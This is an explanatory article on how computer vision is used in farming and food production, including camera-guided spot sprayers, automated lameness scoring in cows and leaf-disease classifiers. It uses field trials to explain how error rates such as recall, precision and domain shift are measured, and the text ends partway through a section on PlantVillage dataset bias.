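# Computer vision in farming and food production: uses, errors and assurance

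## How farms and food plants use cameras, and how errors are measured

Computer vision is software that draws information from images. Farms and food businesses use it for work that people otherwise do by eye, such as telling weeds from crops, noticing that an animal is ill or picking damaged fruit off a belt. Early systems applied rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as a range of colours that counted as leaf. Most systems today use a trained model, which is a large mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted until its output matches the labels on many example images. *Computer Vision Meets Generative Models in Agriculture* (Min, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 309 publications, explains that hand-written rules worked in controlled settings but failed in the field because the light fluctuated and leaves hid one another. Trained models cope better, though the same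 conditions still cause many of their errors.

### Uses from the field to the slaughterhouse

Satellites and drones photograph crops, often in wavelengths the eye cannot see, and software turns the pictures into maps of plant growth. Growers use these maps to decide which areas to inspect on foot, or where to add water or fertiliser. Images collected over a season also help to forecast the yield before harvest.

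Weeding machines use cameras to tell weeds from crop plants. Vision Systems Design's *Precision Agriculture* describes several. John Deere's See & Spray applies herbicide only where its cameras detect weeds, and the Norwegian firm Dimensions Agri Technologies sells a similar add-on, Ecopatch, with 6 to 12 camera units along the spray boom. Carbon Robotics' machine burns weeds with lasers, and Aigen is testing a small robot that cuts them off at the root. Other systems identify crop diseases from photographs of leaves, so that growers can decide whether to treat the plants and with what.

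At harvest, cameras locate each fruit for a picking arm. For the University of Auckland doctoral thesis *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, Bell (2019) built a picking mechanism that could reach over 80% of the fruit in a cluttered canopy, compared with under 70% for the best earlier design. These figures measure the arm's reach, not the camera's accuracy. A harvesting robot can leave fruit behind because it fails to detect the fruit or because it detects the fruit but can't reach it.

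Farms usually use images of animals to identify the individuals that need attention. Cameras in barns track how cows walk, and cameras in Norwegian sea cages count the parasitic lice on salmon, which helps determine when a farm must treat its fish. Optical sorters in packhouses and factories grade produce by size, colour and defects, and reject foreign objects such as plastic. Slaughterhouses have begun to photograph carcasses to help decide which need a closer look before the meat is sold.

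Among livestock uses, there is unusually good field evidence for detecting lameness, a painful disorder of gait, in dairy cows. *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring*, a 2026 review, traces 70–90% of cases to hoof lesions, and *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* gives an average prevalence of 22.8% across studies worldwide, with a range from 5.1% to 45%. Farms normally find lame cows by watching them walk, which takes too long in large herds. The commercial system CattleEye films cows from above as they leave the milking parlour and gives each one a mobility score. *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) compared its weekly average scores with those of four trained vets on 11 British farms, using 40,116 pairs of scores. Camera and vets agreed on whether a cow was lame more than 80% of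 the time, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most cows are not lame. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.23–0.38. A vet also recorded the foot lesions of 2,515 cows. The camera had flagged 53% of the cows with severe lesions and 26% of those without, while vets scoring a subset of 758 cows by eye flagged 60% and 22%. The camera therefore came close to the vets, but both missed many cows with severe lesions. One advantage of the camera over a weekly visit is that the scores of cows with severe lesions were already raised 23 days before trimming.

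### How many farms use it

Official statistics seldom count cameras separately. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reported that 22% of American farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. The survey question covered satellite-guided steering, yield mapping, drones, electronic ear tags and robotic milking, so the share using computer vision is smaller, by an unknown amount. Use of precision agriculture ranged from 50% of farms in North Dakota to 4% in West Virginia. The national figure is lowered by small farms, which buy less of this equipment, because the US counts any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year as a farm. Investigate Midwest's *Trump drone tariffs target a technology still used unevenly across US farms* (2026) cites federal figures for 2023 showing that 12% of large family farms used drones, compared with 2% of small ones.

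Purdue University's *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) asked 93 dealers in seed, fertiliser and pesticides to estimate the share of acres in their area on which farmers used each technology.

| Technology (share of acres, dealers' estimates) | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial imagery | 31% | 21% | 22% |
| Drone imagery | 17% | 10% | 8% |
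| Weed detection by camera on a sprayer | not asked | 2% | 5% |
| Robots for scouting | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Robots for weeding | 3% | 1% | 2% |

These figures are informed guesses, mostly from the Midwest, and different dealers answer each year, so a shift of two or three points may mean nothing. The fall in imagery is larger, but it may partly reflect how dealers sell it. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026), which gives first results from the 2026 round, notes that dealers may bundle images into a scouting or data service. In that round, figures for camera-based weed detection were still mostly in single digits. Profitability is one plausible reason, as CropLife (2026) reported in a companion article that a third of the dealers who answered about it were losing money on the service, and half did not know whether they were.

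European figures look similar. About 18% of EU farms with farmland used some form of precision farming in 2023, according to Eurostat numbers in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026). The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, surveyed 1,444 farmers in nine member states in 2024. *The State of Digitalisation in EU Agriculture*, Rossetti's blog post on the results, reports that 22% used satellite-based maps, 3% used drones for monitoring, and 87% did not intend to adopt drones within five years.

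### From image to action

In nearly all of these systems, a camera takes an image and a trained model turns it into a score. Software then triggers an action if the score is above a threshold.

CattleEye, for example, scores cows for lameness from video. *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The camera needs at least 40 frames of a cow, about two seconds of walking. Software tracks the outline of her body from frame to frame and identifies her by coat pattern and head shape. It then marks reference points on her body and records how their positions change. A convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image analysis, converts those movements into a score from 0 (walks well) to 100 (very lame). British vets and farmers grade mobility from 0 to 3, so the researchers gave each grade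 25 points and counted a cow as lame from 50 upwards. The farm then decides what to do, such as putting her on the list for hoof trimming.

The threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Two cows scoring 49 and 51 walk almost alike, but only one goes on the list because the threshold falls between their scores.

Some machines apply a further rule after detecting weeds to decide whether to spray. In Ecopatch, a trained model finds the weeds, and a hand-written calculation then compares the cost of spraying with the benefit, given how dense the weeds are. The firm's technology chief told Vision Systems Design that a few scattered weeds do not reduce yield, and that spraying them year after year breeds resistance. Such a machine may therefore leave a weed unsprayed even though its camera detected it. Anyone measuring errors first has to decide whether to score the detection of weeds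 or the decision to spray them.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a sprayer's software examines 1,000 patches of a field image, 50 of which contain a weed. It detects 45 of those weeds and reports weeds in 20 patches that have none.

| | Weed present | No weed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a weed | 45 | 20 (false alarms) | 65 |
| System reports nothing | 5 (misses) | 930 | 935 |
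| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A miss is a real target that the system fails to detect, and a false alarm is a detection where no target is present. Recall is the share of real targets that the system detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. If a system checks 50 targets and 950 non-targets, detects 45 of the targets and raises 20 false alarms, its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its precision is 45 out of 65, or 69%. Veterinary studies call recall "sensitivity" and usually report it alongside specificity, the share of non-targets that the system does not flag (here 930 out of 950, or 98%).

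Accuracy, the share of all patches that the system gets right, is 97.5% in this example. It is higher than either recall or precision but much less informative, because software that never reported a weed would still reach 95%. Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues (2026), in *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, reviewed 43 studies of automated lameness detection with reported accuracies from 70% to 98%. A reader cannot tell which of those systems would be useful without knowing the recall and the share of lame cows in each herd.

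A recent American test shows how much the choice of statistic matters. In *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, Poudel, Shepley and Cramer (2026) compared two commercial camera systems with a human scorer between April 2025 and January 2026. For severe lameness, they report near-perfect agreement, with coefficients of 0.96 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. But only 2.3–2.9% of the cows were severely lame, so a system that flagged no cows as severely lame would have agreed with the scorer about 97% of the time. Recall for severe lameness was 34% for one system and 38% for the other. Some of the missed cows may still have crossed the lower threshold for ordinary lameness, and the small number of severe cases leaves wide margins of error. Even so, "near-perfect" poorly describes a system that misses more than half of the worst cases. For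 lameness of any degree, recall was 47% and 51%, with specificity around 79%. At those rates, in a herd where 27% of cows are lame (the middle of the range Poudel and colleagues observed), slightly under half of the cows flagged would be lame in the scorer's judgement.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. With invented but typical numbers for the same 50 weeds:

| Threshold | Weeds detected | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
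|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 5 | 70% | 88% |
| Middle | 45 | 20 | 90% | 69% |
| Low | 49 | 80 | 98% | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches four more weeds but adds 60 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed weed and a false alarm each do on the farm. All three rows use the same model, so a manufacturer can quote a high recall for any product by setting the threshold low and leaving out the precision.

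Precision also falls when targets become rarer, even if the system has not changed. At the middle threshold, in a cleaner field with 50 weeds spread over 10,000 patches instead of 1,000, the system would still find 45 weeds. But it would also check ten times as much bare ground and produce about 210 false alarms, so precision would drop from 69% to 18%. Trials often use weedy plots or herds with many lame cows because these yield more data, so their precision figures do not apply where weeds or lameness are rare.

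### Domain shift

These rates apply to the images on which they were measured. Domain shift is a difference between the images used to train a model and the images it receives in use, and it usually raises the error rate. *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a case where the task and the kind of input stay the same but the probability distribution of the inputs differs, so P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), where S is the source (the training images), T is the target (the images in use) and X is the image data.

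Such differences are common in farming. The sun is lower in October than in June, so shadows are longer. Dust settles on the lens. A model trained on weed seedlings may be given pictures of weeds in flower, or the farm may switch to a variety with darker leaves. Soil colour varies between regions, and a replacement camera may render green differently. Hu and colleagues show aerial pictures of the same ground in Ghaziabad, India, with different vegetation and light in the rainy and dry seasons. They report that models trained in laboratories or on demonstration farms often lose much of their accuracy in ordinary fields. The same problem occurs in barns. According to *Video-based Automatic Lameness Detection of Dairy Cows using Pose Estimation* (2024), older methods that separated the cow from the background worked in experiments but were less applicable in practice because the background and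 light changed.

Domain shift is hard for a driver to notice because the model returns a score for every image, whether or not it resembles the training images. Developers can also hide it by accident. If a developer takes 10,000 photographs on one farm, trains on 8,000 and tests on the other 2,000, both sets share the same soil, season and camera, so the test measures only how well the model does on that farm that year.

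The obvious remedy is to collect labelled images from more places, but labels are expensive because it takes an agronomist or a plant pathologist to tell one leaf disease from another. One cheaper method is to weight each training image by w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), which is how common such an image is in the target setting divided by how common it was in training, so that pictures resembling the new farm count for more. Another is to generate artificial images of rare conditions. Min and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a drone that would generate pictures of nutrient-starved maize to suit the day's light and retrain its model on the spot. With either method, somebody still has to test the adapted model on real images from the new setting.

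### When the reference standard is wrong

Counting misses requires knowing where the real targets are. A system's output is scored against a reference standard, which in farming is often one person's judgement. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tested how good that judgement is by having two experienced vets and the CattleEye camera system score the same cows on two farms. Neither vet knew the other's scores. With the first vet as the reference, CattleEye had a recall of 51% and a specificity of 90%, and the second vet had a recall of 51% and a specificity of 92%.

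If the first vet's judgements are taken as the truth, the second vet misses half of all lame cows, probably because the two disagree about borderline animals, which each of them sees for a few seconds in a moving queue. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which the average kappa between observers rose only from 0.48 to 0.52 after training. Even a flawless camera could not score much better than a second vet against such a reference, because every mistake by the first vet would count as a mistake by the camera. Such mistakes must account for some of the low recall that Poudel and colleagues measured, but how much cannot be worked out from their figures.

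Examining the hoof gives a firmer standard. In the 2023 study, the camera flagged 52% of the cows with potentially painful lesions and the first vet only 29%, which the study presents as a point in the camera's favour. But the published rates imply that only about 21 of the 84 cows sampled had such lesions. The camera flagged 11 of them and the vet 6, and a difference of five cows is weak support for a general claim. In the later and much larger comparison by Siachos and colleagues, which counted severe lesions, the vets did slightly better than the camera. Lesions are an imperfect standard too, because 10–30% of lameness does not involve the hoof, and a lesion does not always make a cow limp.

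### Validation and routine checks

Validation is evidence, gathered before anyone relies on a system, that it does its job in the conditions of use. A routine check is a test repeated during use to show that a validated system still works. A trial on 11 farms can establish that a product detects lame cows about as well as a vet does, but not whether it works on a twelfth farm where somebody has knocked the camera sideways. A daily test can reveal the crooked camera, but it cannot make up for a model that never worked on that breed of cow.

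AHDB's *Position statement on the use of automated detection methods for lameness*, guidance from the British farming levy body's mobility steering group, calls for both. It recommends validation against mobility scores and lesions in independent, peer-reviewed studies, preferably including farms that contributed no training data, which directly tests for domain shift. The guidance allows the results to appear up to two years after a product goes on sale, so a farm may buy a system before any published evidence exists. During that period, it calls for visual and lesion assessment to run concurrently.

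AHDB recommends regular calibration and continued scoring by eye, together with lesion records, to confirm that the technology works on each farm. It also asks for systems that let the farmer adjust the balance between sensitivity and specificity by moving the threshold. This is sensible, since a farm with a hoof trimmer on site can tolerate more false alarms than one that waits a fortnight for a visit. However, it makes validation studies harder to apply, because they measure error rates at the threshold the researchers used, and a farmer who changes the threshold also changes those rates.

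### What an error can cost

How much validation a system needs depends on the harm its errors do. There are three kinds of harm, and the most common is lost yield or money. A missed weed competes with the crop, and a false alarm wastes herbicide. Hudson and colleagues put the cost of a case of lameness at roughly $120–$300, based on studies more than a decade old. A farm can add up such losses over a season and weigh them against the price of the equipment, so it can tolerate a fair number of errors. That calculation leaves out the cow's pain, which is one reason AHDB treats poor recall as a welfare problem.

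Better detection of lameness reduces harm only if somebody treats the cow, and few studies measure whether harm falls. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a University of Liverpool trial in which cows monitored by CattleEye had a quarter of the severe lameness of other cows. The result is encouraging but needs repeating elsewhere, because the trial took place on one farm and the article quotes CattleEye's own sales staff.

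The second kind of harm is unsafe food. When a sorter misses a piece of hard plastic, or an inspection system misses a contaminated carcass, the consequences fall on the person who eats the product, who had no say in the threshold. The producer pays for every false alarm in discarded food and stopped lines. Commercial pressure therefore favours a higher threshold and more misses, unless a regulator or a large customer pushes the other way.

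The third is injury to people near the machines. A recall of 90% is good for weeds, but a driverless tractor that failed to detect one person in ten would be unacceptable. Averages over many images are also a weak guide to this risk, because the software may detect a standing adult in thousands of consecutive frames and still miss a child crouching in tall grass. A test set may contain few or no such pictures.

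## Spraying herbicide only where a camera sees weeds

Farmers usually spray a whole field with herbicide at one rate, a practice called broadcast spraying. Weeds tend to grow in patches, so much of that herbicide lands on the crop or on bare soil. A spot sprayer uses cameras to find the weeds and opens its nozzles only over them. The American machinery maker John Deere launched one, See & Spray, in 2021, and university weed scientists have since tested it in several states. Spraying where there are no weeds does little harm, because farmers use herbicides that the crop tolerates. Missing a weed matters more, since it may set seed.

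### One pass through a field

The sprayer's nozzles sit on a boom that is typically 120 feet wide. The Messenger's *John Deere* (2025) reports 36 cameras along the boom, about one every three feet. At 15 mph the sprayer moves 22 feet each second, and in that time the cameras scan more than 2,500 square feet, according to John Deere (2025).

*Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes how processors on the sprayer analyse the images as it drives. A trained model estimates how likely each pixel is to show a weed, a crop plant or neither. If the probability of a weed is above the threshold, the software treats that spot as a weed, works out where it lies relative to the boom, and opens every nozzle whose spray can reach it. At 15 mph, the machine has about 45 milliseconds to do all this for each foot between the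 spot a camera sees and the spot a nozzle hits. The boom also has to stay at a steady height, because the calculation depends on how high the cameras and nozzles are above the ground.

The nozzles in these tests sprayed overlapping fans at least 100 degrees wide, so a single weed triggered several of them and the sprayed patch was much larger than the plant. This used extra herbicide, but it also hit some weeds that the cameras had missed next to one they detected. A separate buffer setting controlled how many nozzles opened and for how long.

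The operator chooses one of five sensitivity levels, each with its own threshold for spraying. In the 2022 software, the highest sensitivity had a threshold of 0.4, so the machine sprayed anything with more than a 40% estimated chance of being a weed. The threshold was 0.7 at medium sensitivity and 0.9 at the lowest. When the researchers set the threshold to zero, the machine sprayed everything.

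### Any green plant, or only the weeds

Before planting, or in a field left fallow, every green plant is unwanted, so a sprayer can detect weeds by colour alone. The trade calls this "green on brown", and farmers have had such machines for decades. John Deere's *See & Spray Ultimate* describes the company's Select version as using colour detection and being for fallow ground only.

Once the crop is up, the sprayer has to distinguish weeds from the crop ("green on green"). This is hard because leaves overlap, the crop covers young weeds, and the same species looks different from field to field. Deere's Premium and Ultimate versions do this with separate trained models for corn, cotton, soybeans and fallow land. Ultimate also has two tanks, so it can spray one mix over the whole field and another only on weeds.

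*John Deere Unveils See & Spray Gen 2 for Precision Weed Control* (Leonida, 2026) describes a second-generation sprayer with a top speed of 16 mph, boom lights for night work and a front-facing camera placed to collect less dust. *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (AgriNews, 2026) adds that the machine, sold for model year 2027, has sharper cameras and faster processors, and works in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beet and edible beans as well as the earlier crops. It can also vary the fungicide dose according to how much living plant material the cameras detect, and map weeds during broadcast spraying. The trials described below all used earlier versions. New crops and artificial light both cause domain shift, so the error rates from those trials may not apply to the new machine.

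### Deere's own figures

Deere announced that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025, cut their use of non-residual herbicide by nearly 50% on average, and saved nearly 31 million gallons of herbicide mix. Non-residual herbicides kill the plants they touch. The 50% figure excludes residual herbicides, which farmers normally spread across the whole field because they stay in the soil and kill seedlings as they emerge.

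The gallons saved are less impressive than they sound because the spray mix is mostly water. The figure also appears to be an estimate. For 2024, John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported 8 million gallons saved on just over a million acres, and according to a footnote, the company assumed 15 gallons of mix per acre. At that rate, saving 31 million gallons on five million acres would be a reduction of about 41%. The 2025 figures are consistent with each other only if farmers were applying closer to 12 gallons per acre.

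Deere compiled these numbers itself. They measure how much herbicide was left unsprayed but not how many weeds died. The larger reductions on Deere's product pages, such as "more than two-thirds" for Ultimate, come from its internal trials.

Only broad statements are available so far for the 2026 season. The trade magazine Farm Equipment reported from Deere's August earnings call that customers were using the system on significantly more acres than a year earlier and saving more than 50% on herbicide. About a third of the North American sprayers then on order included it. *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026) also lists growing adoption among the company's results for the year.

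### Savings in university trials

Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) reports on an Ultimate machine that sprayed five soybean fields, 415 acres in all, in a wet spring. All five had received a residual herbicide earlier. The savings were 91%, 88%, 87%, 71% and 44%, or 76% overall, worth about $6,500 or $15.70 an acre. The lowest came from a field where rain had weakened the residual herbicide and scouts had found enough weeds to justify spraying everything.

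Drone pictures and later field visits showed dead weeds where the machine had sprayed and clean rows once the crop canopy had closed. The demonstration gives good evidence of how much herbicide the machine saved on those fields. It gives weaker evidence that the machine killed as many weeds as a broadcast sprayer would have, because there were no neighbouring strips of broadcast spraying for comparison.

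*Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 Nebraska trial that compared See & Spray with broadcast spraying in soybeans. Weed control was about equal. Three weeks after the first spray, waterhemp control was 92% with spot spraying and 91% with broadcast spraying. But the researchers had used no residual herbicide, weeds came up nearly everywhere, and the machine saved no more than 5% of the herbicide. A sprayer that covers at least 95% of the ground will hit most weeds whether or not its cameras detect them, so the equal control is weak evidence of how well the cameras detect weeds.

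A year earlier the same group had tested a rival sprayer from Greeneye Technology in corn, this time after a residual herbicide, and saved 87–94% of the spot-sprayed mix. Control of Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed, was 99% with either method. This was also an easy test for the cameras, because a second tank was spraying other herbicides over the whole plot, and those alone gave 93% control.

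*Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), from the Weed Science Society of America, also reports lower herbicide costs without worse weed control. It covers trials in Kansas and Illinois of ONE SMART SPRAY, made by a joint venture of BASF and Bosch. Across all these trials, the saving depends mainly on how weedy the field is. To save a lot, a farmer has to keep most weeds from emerging, usually by paying for a good residual herbicide.

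### How many weeds the sprayer misses

In 2022, Avent and colleagues measured misses directly in 11 experiments in corn, cotton and soybeans across five states. They used a small research sprayer built by Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary behind See & Spray. Before each pass they marked individual weeds with numbered stakes and recorded each weed's species, size and position. After checking that the stakes did not set off the nozzles, they added blue dye to the herbicide, so that any weed without dye after the pass was a miss. They marked 7,971 weeds and analysed 7,164, leaving out very large plants, which the sprayer never missed, and species with too few observations.

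The sensitivity setting mattered more than anything else the researchers recorded. The table gives their estimates for inch-tall pigweed between soybean rows. The figures for three-inch plants come from *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, advice to farmers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues based on the research.

| Sensitivity | Threshold in 2022 | 1-inch pigweed treated | 3-inch pigweed treated |
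|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91% | 95% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73% | 82% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 53% | 70% |

The share of weeds sprayed also depended on species. Averaged over the other factors, the sprayer treated 98% of morning glories, which spread flat leaves under the camera, but only 85% of yellow nutsedge, which is thin and upright. It treated a slightly smaller share of weeds in the crop row than between rows.

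These percentages are probably higher than the cameras' recall, because a plant counted as treated if it had dye on it, even when the nozzle had opened for its neighbour. They are more useful to a farmer than recall, but they may not apply to a machine with narrower nozzles, which would hit fewer plants by chance.

Deere and Blue River paid for the research, and three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River. Neither company had an obvious interest in publishing a 53% hit rate, which makes that result easier to believe. But Deere has updated the software since 2022, and the paper warns that its figures may understate how well current machines perform.

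### What a miss costs in yield

Weed scientists often estimate the crop lost to surviving weeds with a hyperbolic formula:

YL = I·D / (1 + I·D/A)

YL is the percentage yield loss and D is the number of weeds per square metre. I is the loss each weed causes when weeds are sparse, and A is the maximum loss at any weed density. The first few weeds each reduce yield by almost the full I. As density rises, weeds also compete with one another, so each extra weed causes less loss and the total levels off towards A.

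With illustrative values of I = 5% and A = 60%, a field with 4 weeds per square metre loses 20 / (1 + 20/60), or 15%, of its yield if the weeds are left alone. If a sprayer finds 95% of them and kills every one it finds, 0.2 per square metre survive and reduce the yield by about 1%. At 99% recall, 0.04 survive and the loss is about 0.2%.

If all 4 weeds were one-inch pigweed, the treatment rates in the table would mean yield losses of roughly 2% at the highest sensitivity, 5% at medium and 8% at the lowest. These figures are too high for most farms because they are based on a single pass, and a second usually follows. Still, the difference between settings is large enough to matter. With soybeans at an assumed $10 a bushel and a yield of 63 bushels an acre, each percentage point of yield lost costs about $6 an acre.

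### Seeds and resistance

The formula covers one season and leaves out the seeds that surviving weeds drop. A single Palmer amaranth plant can produce several hundred thousand seeds.

*Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the Arkansas group followed the same soybean plots for three years, from 2022 to 2024. Every plot received a residual herbicide across its whole area at planting. For the two later sprayings each season, six plots had broadcast spraying, six had See & Spray at its highest sensitivity and six had it at its lowest. The researchers counted the Palmer amaranth still standing at harvest. They also took soil from each plot at the start and end of the trial and grew the seeds it contained in a greenhouse.

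| | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Increase in seedlings from the soil over the trial, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Cost of the two sprayings, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |

At the highest sensitivity, the machine left about as many weeds as broadcast spraying and cost 38% less, including the equipment and Deere's fee. At the lowest sensitivity, it left four times as many, and weed density on those plots at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. Seed blowing in from neighbouring plots may explain some of the increase under the other two treatments.

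A farmer looking only at the harvest would not have noticed the 1,380 surviving weeds per hectare. That is 0.14 per square metre, for which the formula gives a yield loss of about 0.7% with the same illustrative values. But yields were highest on the plots with the most weeds. The lowest setting saved an extra $22 per hectare ($9 an acre), almost entirely in the first spraying, when the machine covered 41% of the ground instead of 58%. In the second, it sprayed nearly half the area at both settings, perhaps because many of the weeds missed earlier had grown large enough to detect.

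More weeds also raise the risk of herbicide resistance, though only indirectly, since a plant that the spray misses entirely is not selected for resistance. Palmer amaranth can grow 29 cm in a week, and glufosinate, one of the main herbicides in the trial, works poorly on weeds taller than about 8 cm. A seedling missed at the first spraying may therefore be too big to kill at the second, usually two weeks later. Other weeds catch only the edge of the spray and survive a partial dose. A field with more weeds is also more likely to contain one with a resistance gene. Arkansas already has a population of Palmer amaranth that resists seven types of herbicide used after the crop emerges. The trial did not measure whether resistance increased, so this argument rests on what is known about weeds in general.

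The makers of Ecopatch (see the previous section) leave scattered weeds unsprayed partly because they think repeated spraying breeds resistance. Leaving weeds unsprayed may be reasonable when they spread slowly, but the Arkansas counts are a strong argument against doing so with Palmer amaranth. The advice to farmers there is to use at least the "high" setting against pigweed, and the lowest setting only for volunteer crops, which grow from grain spilled at the previous harvest and are large and easy to see.

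Spot-spraying residual herbicides can also leave soil unprotected against new weeds. The later sprayings in the Arkansas trial included these herbicides, which reached less of the soil on the low-sensitivity plots. Excluding weeds already missed, those plots had 4,310 weeds per hectare at the second spraying, compared with 840 on the broadcast plots and 989 on the highest-sensitivity plots. The researchers still recommend spreading residual herbicides over the whole field. A two-tank machine can do that in the same pass as spot-spraying, but a farmer with one tank has to drive the field twice.

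### Crop injury from broadcast spraying

Broadcast spraying can harm even a soybean plant that tolerates the herbicide, because the plant uses energy to break the chemical down and the spray can damage its leaves. In AgTechNavigator's *John Deere’s See & Spray saves farmers more than 31m gallons*, Joshua Ladd, Deere's marketing manager for application, gives this explanation for higher yields with See & Spray.

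The figure he was explaining comes from research that Deere commissioned from universities and other outside researchers in seven states. Soybeans under See & Spray yielded an average of 2 bushels an acre more than those under broadcast spraying. The upper end of the range was 4.8 bushels, the number Deere put in its headline. The three-year Arkansas trial, which Blue River and the farmer-funded United Soybean Board paid for, found similar gains of 1.9 bushels an acre at the highest sensitivity and 3.9 at the lowest, but only the larger gain was statistically significant. Arkansas was also one of Deere's seven states, so the two results may share data.

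Koenig Equipment's *Soybean Targeted Spray Technology Study* (2025) summarises one of the seed company Beck's own comparisons, in which the machines sprayed 90–91% of the field and yields matched those from broadcast spraying. Targeted spraying would probably do little to reduce herbicide injury when so much of the crop is still sprayed. Another Koenig Equipment summary (2025) reports slight yield increases over two years.

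A gain of about 2 bushels, roughly 3% of the Arkansas yield, is therefore plausible where the machine leaves much of the field unsprayed. That is more than the 1% of yield lost to surviving weeds in the worked example at 95% recall, so spot spraying can increase yield in a single season even if it misses some weeds. But the same calculation makes the lowest sensitivity look best, because it leaves out the effect in later years of the seed left in the soil.

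### Who checks the sprayer

Under John Deere's Application Savings Guarantee, introduced in 2025, farmers pay only for ground the machine leaves unsprayed, and the fee does not depend on how well weeds are controlled. *Getting Started with See & Spray™ Premium*, from John Deere, lists the price as $5 an acre in a crop and $1 an acre on fallow land, and a footnote defines "savings" by spray volume alone. The machine left 315 acres unsprayed on the five Iowa fields, so the fee would have been about $1,575, a quarter of the value of the herbicide saved.

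Charging by the unsprayed acre protects a farmer from paying for a machine that sprays everything, but not from missed weeds. When the cameras fail to detect a weed, the ground around it counts as unsprayed and the farmer pays for it. The sums are tiny, and Deere has good reason to avoid weedy fields if it wants customers to come back. But the guarantee covers how much ground is left unsprayed, which is easiest to measure, and not whether the weeds are killed. Heavy users can instead buy an unlimited licence for $28,000, which is cheaper above 5,600 unsprayed acres of crop and means that misses don't affect the fee.

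The operator has little information for choosing a setting. According to the dye study, the screen offers a scale from lowest to highest but doesn't show each level's threshold or the size of weed it will catch. Deere can also change the thresholds from year to year based on its own tests, and it released three software updates in 2025, so a "medium" setting that worked well one summer may behave differently the next. Avent and colleagues ask for more transparency and suggest letting the operator enter a weed size, with the machine then choosing a threshold that treats more than 90% of weeds that size.

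Their stakes and blue dye come closest, among these trials, to an independent test protocol. The method is cheap, works on any brand of sprayer and does not depend on the manufacturer's software for its result. A farmer or adviser could do a simpler version as a routine check by marking some small weeds, adding dye to the tank, driving the sprayer over them and counting the ones without dye. The machine's weed maps cannot replace this check because they show only what the cameras detected.

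The US Environmental Protection Agency gives spot spraying some credit. Under its 2024 herbicide strategy, meant to protect endangered species, the agency may require herbicide users to take measures that limit harm beyond the field, and it awards points for those measures. As the Arkansas group reads the strategy, the reductions in sprayed area at the highest and lowest sensitivity would each earn two points. Like Deere's fee, the credit depends on how much ground is left unsprayed. The researchers in the dye study worried that this would tempt operators to lower the sensitivity, but based on the three-year results, doing so would earn no extra points.

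## Diagnosing crop disease from photographs of leaves

Diagnosing disease is harder than telling weeds from crop, as a sprayer does, because many conditions, including fungal infections, viruses, insect damage and lack of nutrients, look alike on a leaf but need different treatments. Researchers have reported accuracy of around 99% since 2016. Many of those scores come from test photographs taken in the same way as the training photographs, and accuracy usually falls steeply on photographs from other sources.

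### PlantVillage

Many of the high scores come from PlantVillage, a public dataset of about 54,300 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, released in 2015. The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and took its picture outdoors with the same digital camera. Every image has one of 38 labels, such as "potato, late blight" or "apple, healthy".

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two convolutional neural networks on these images in 60 configurations. They varied the network, the share of images used for training, and whether the pictures were in colour, in greyscale or without their background. Their best model trained on 80% of the images and labelled 99.35% of the rest correctly. Accuracy was still 98% when they trained on 20%, which suggests that the images within each class are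 very alike.

Mohanty and colleagues also tested a model on 121 photographs from other sources, such as the websites of university advisory services. It labelled 38 (31.4%) correctly. Guessing among 38 labels would give 2.6%, so some of what the model had learned carried over to the new photographs. Farmers know which crop they are growing, and when the researchers limited the model to labels for the right crop, accuracy rose to about 48%, against 27% for guessing. The researchers expected that more data, and more varied data, would be enough to improve these figures substantially.

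### Clues in the background

A later experiment gave reason to doubt that. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every PlantVillage image to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the edges. These pixels show the background and contain no information about disease. A simple model trained on them named the right crop and disease for 49.0% of test images. The same procedure on a standard set of handwritten digits gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

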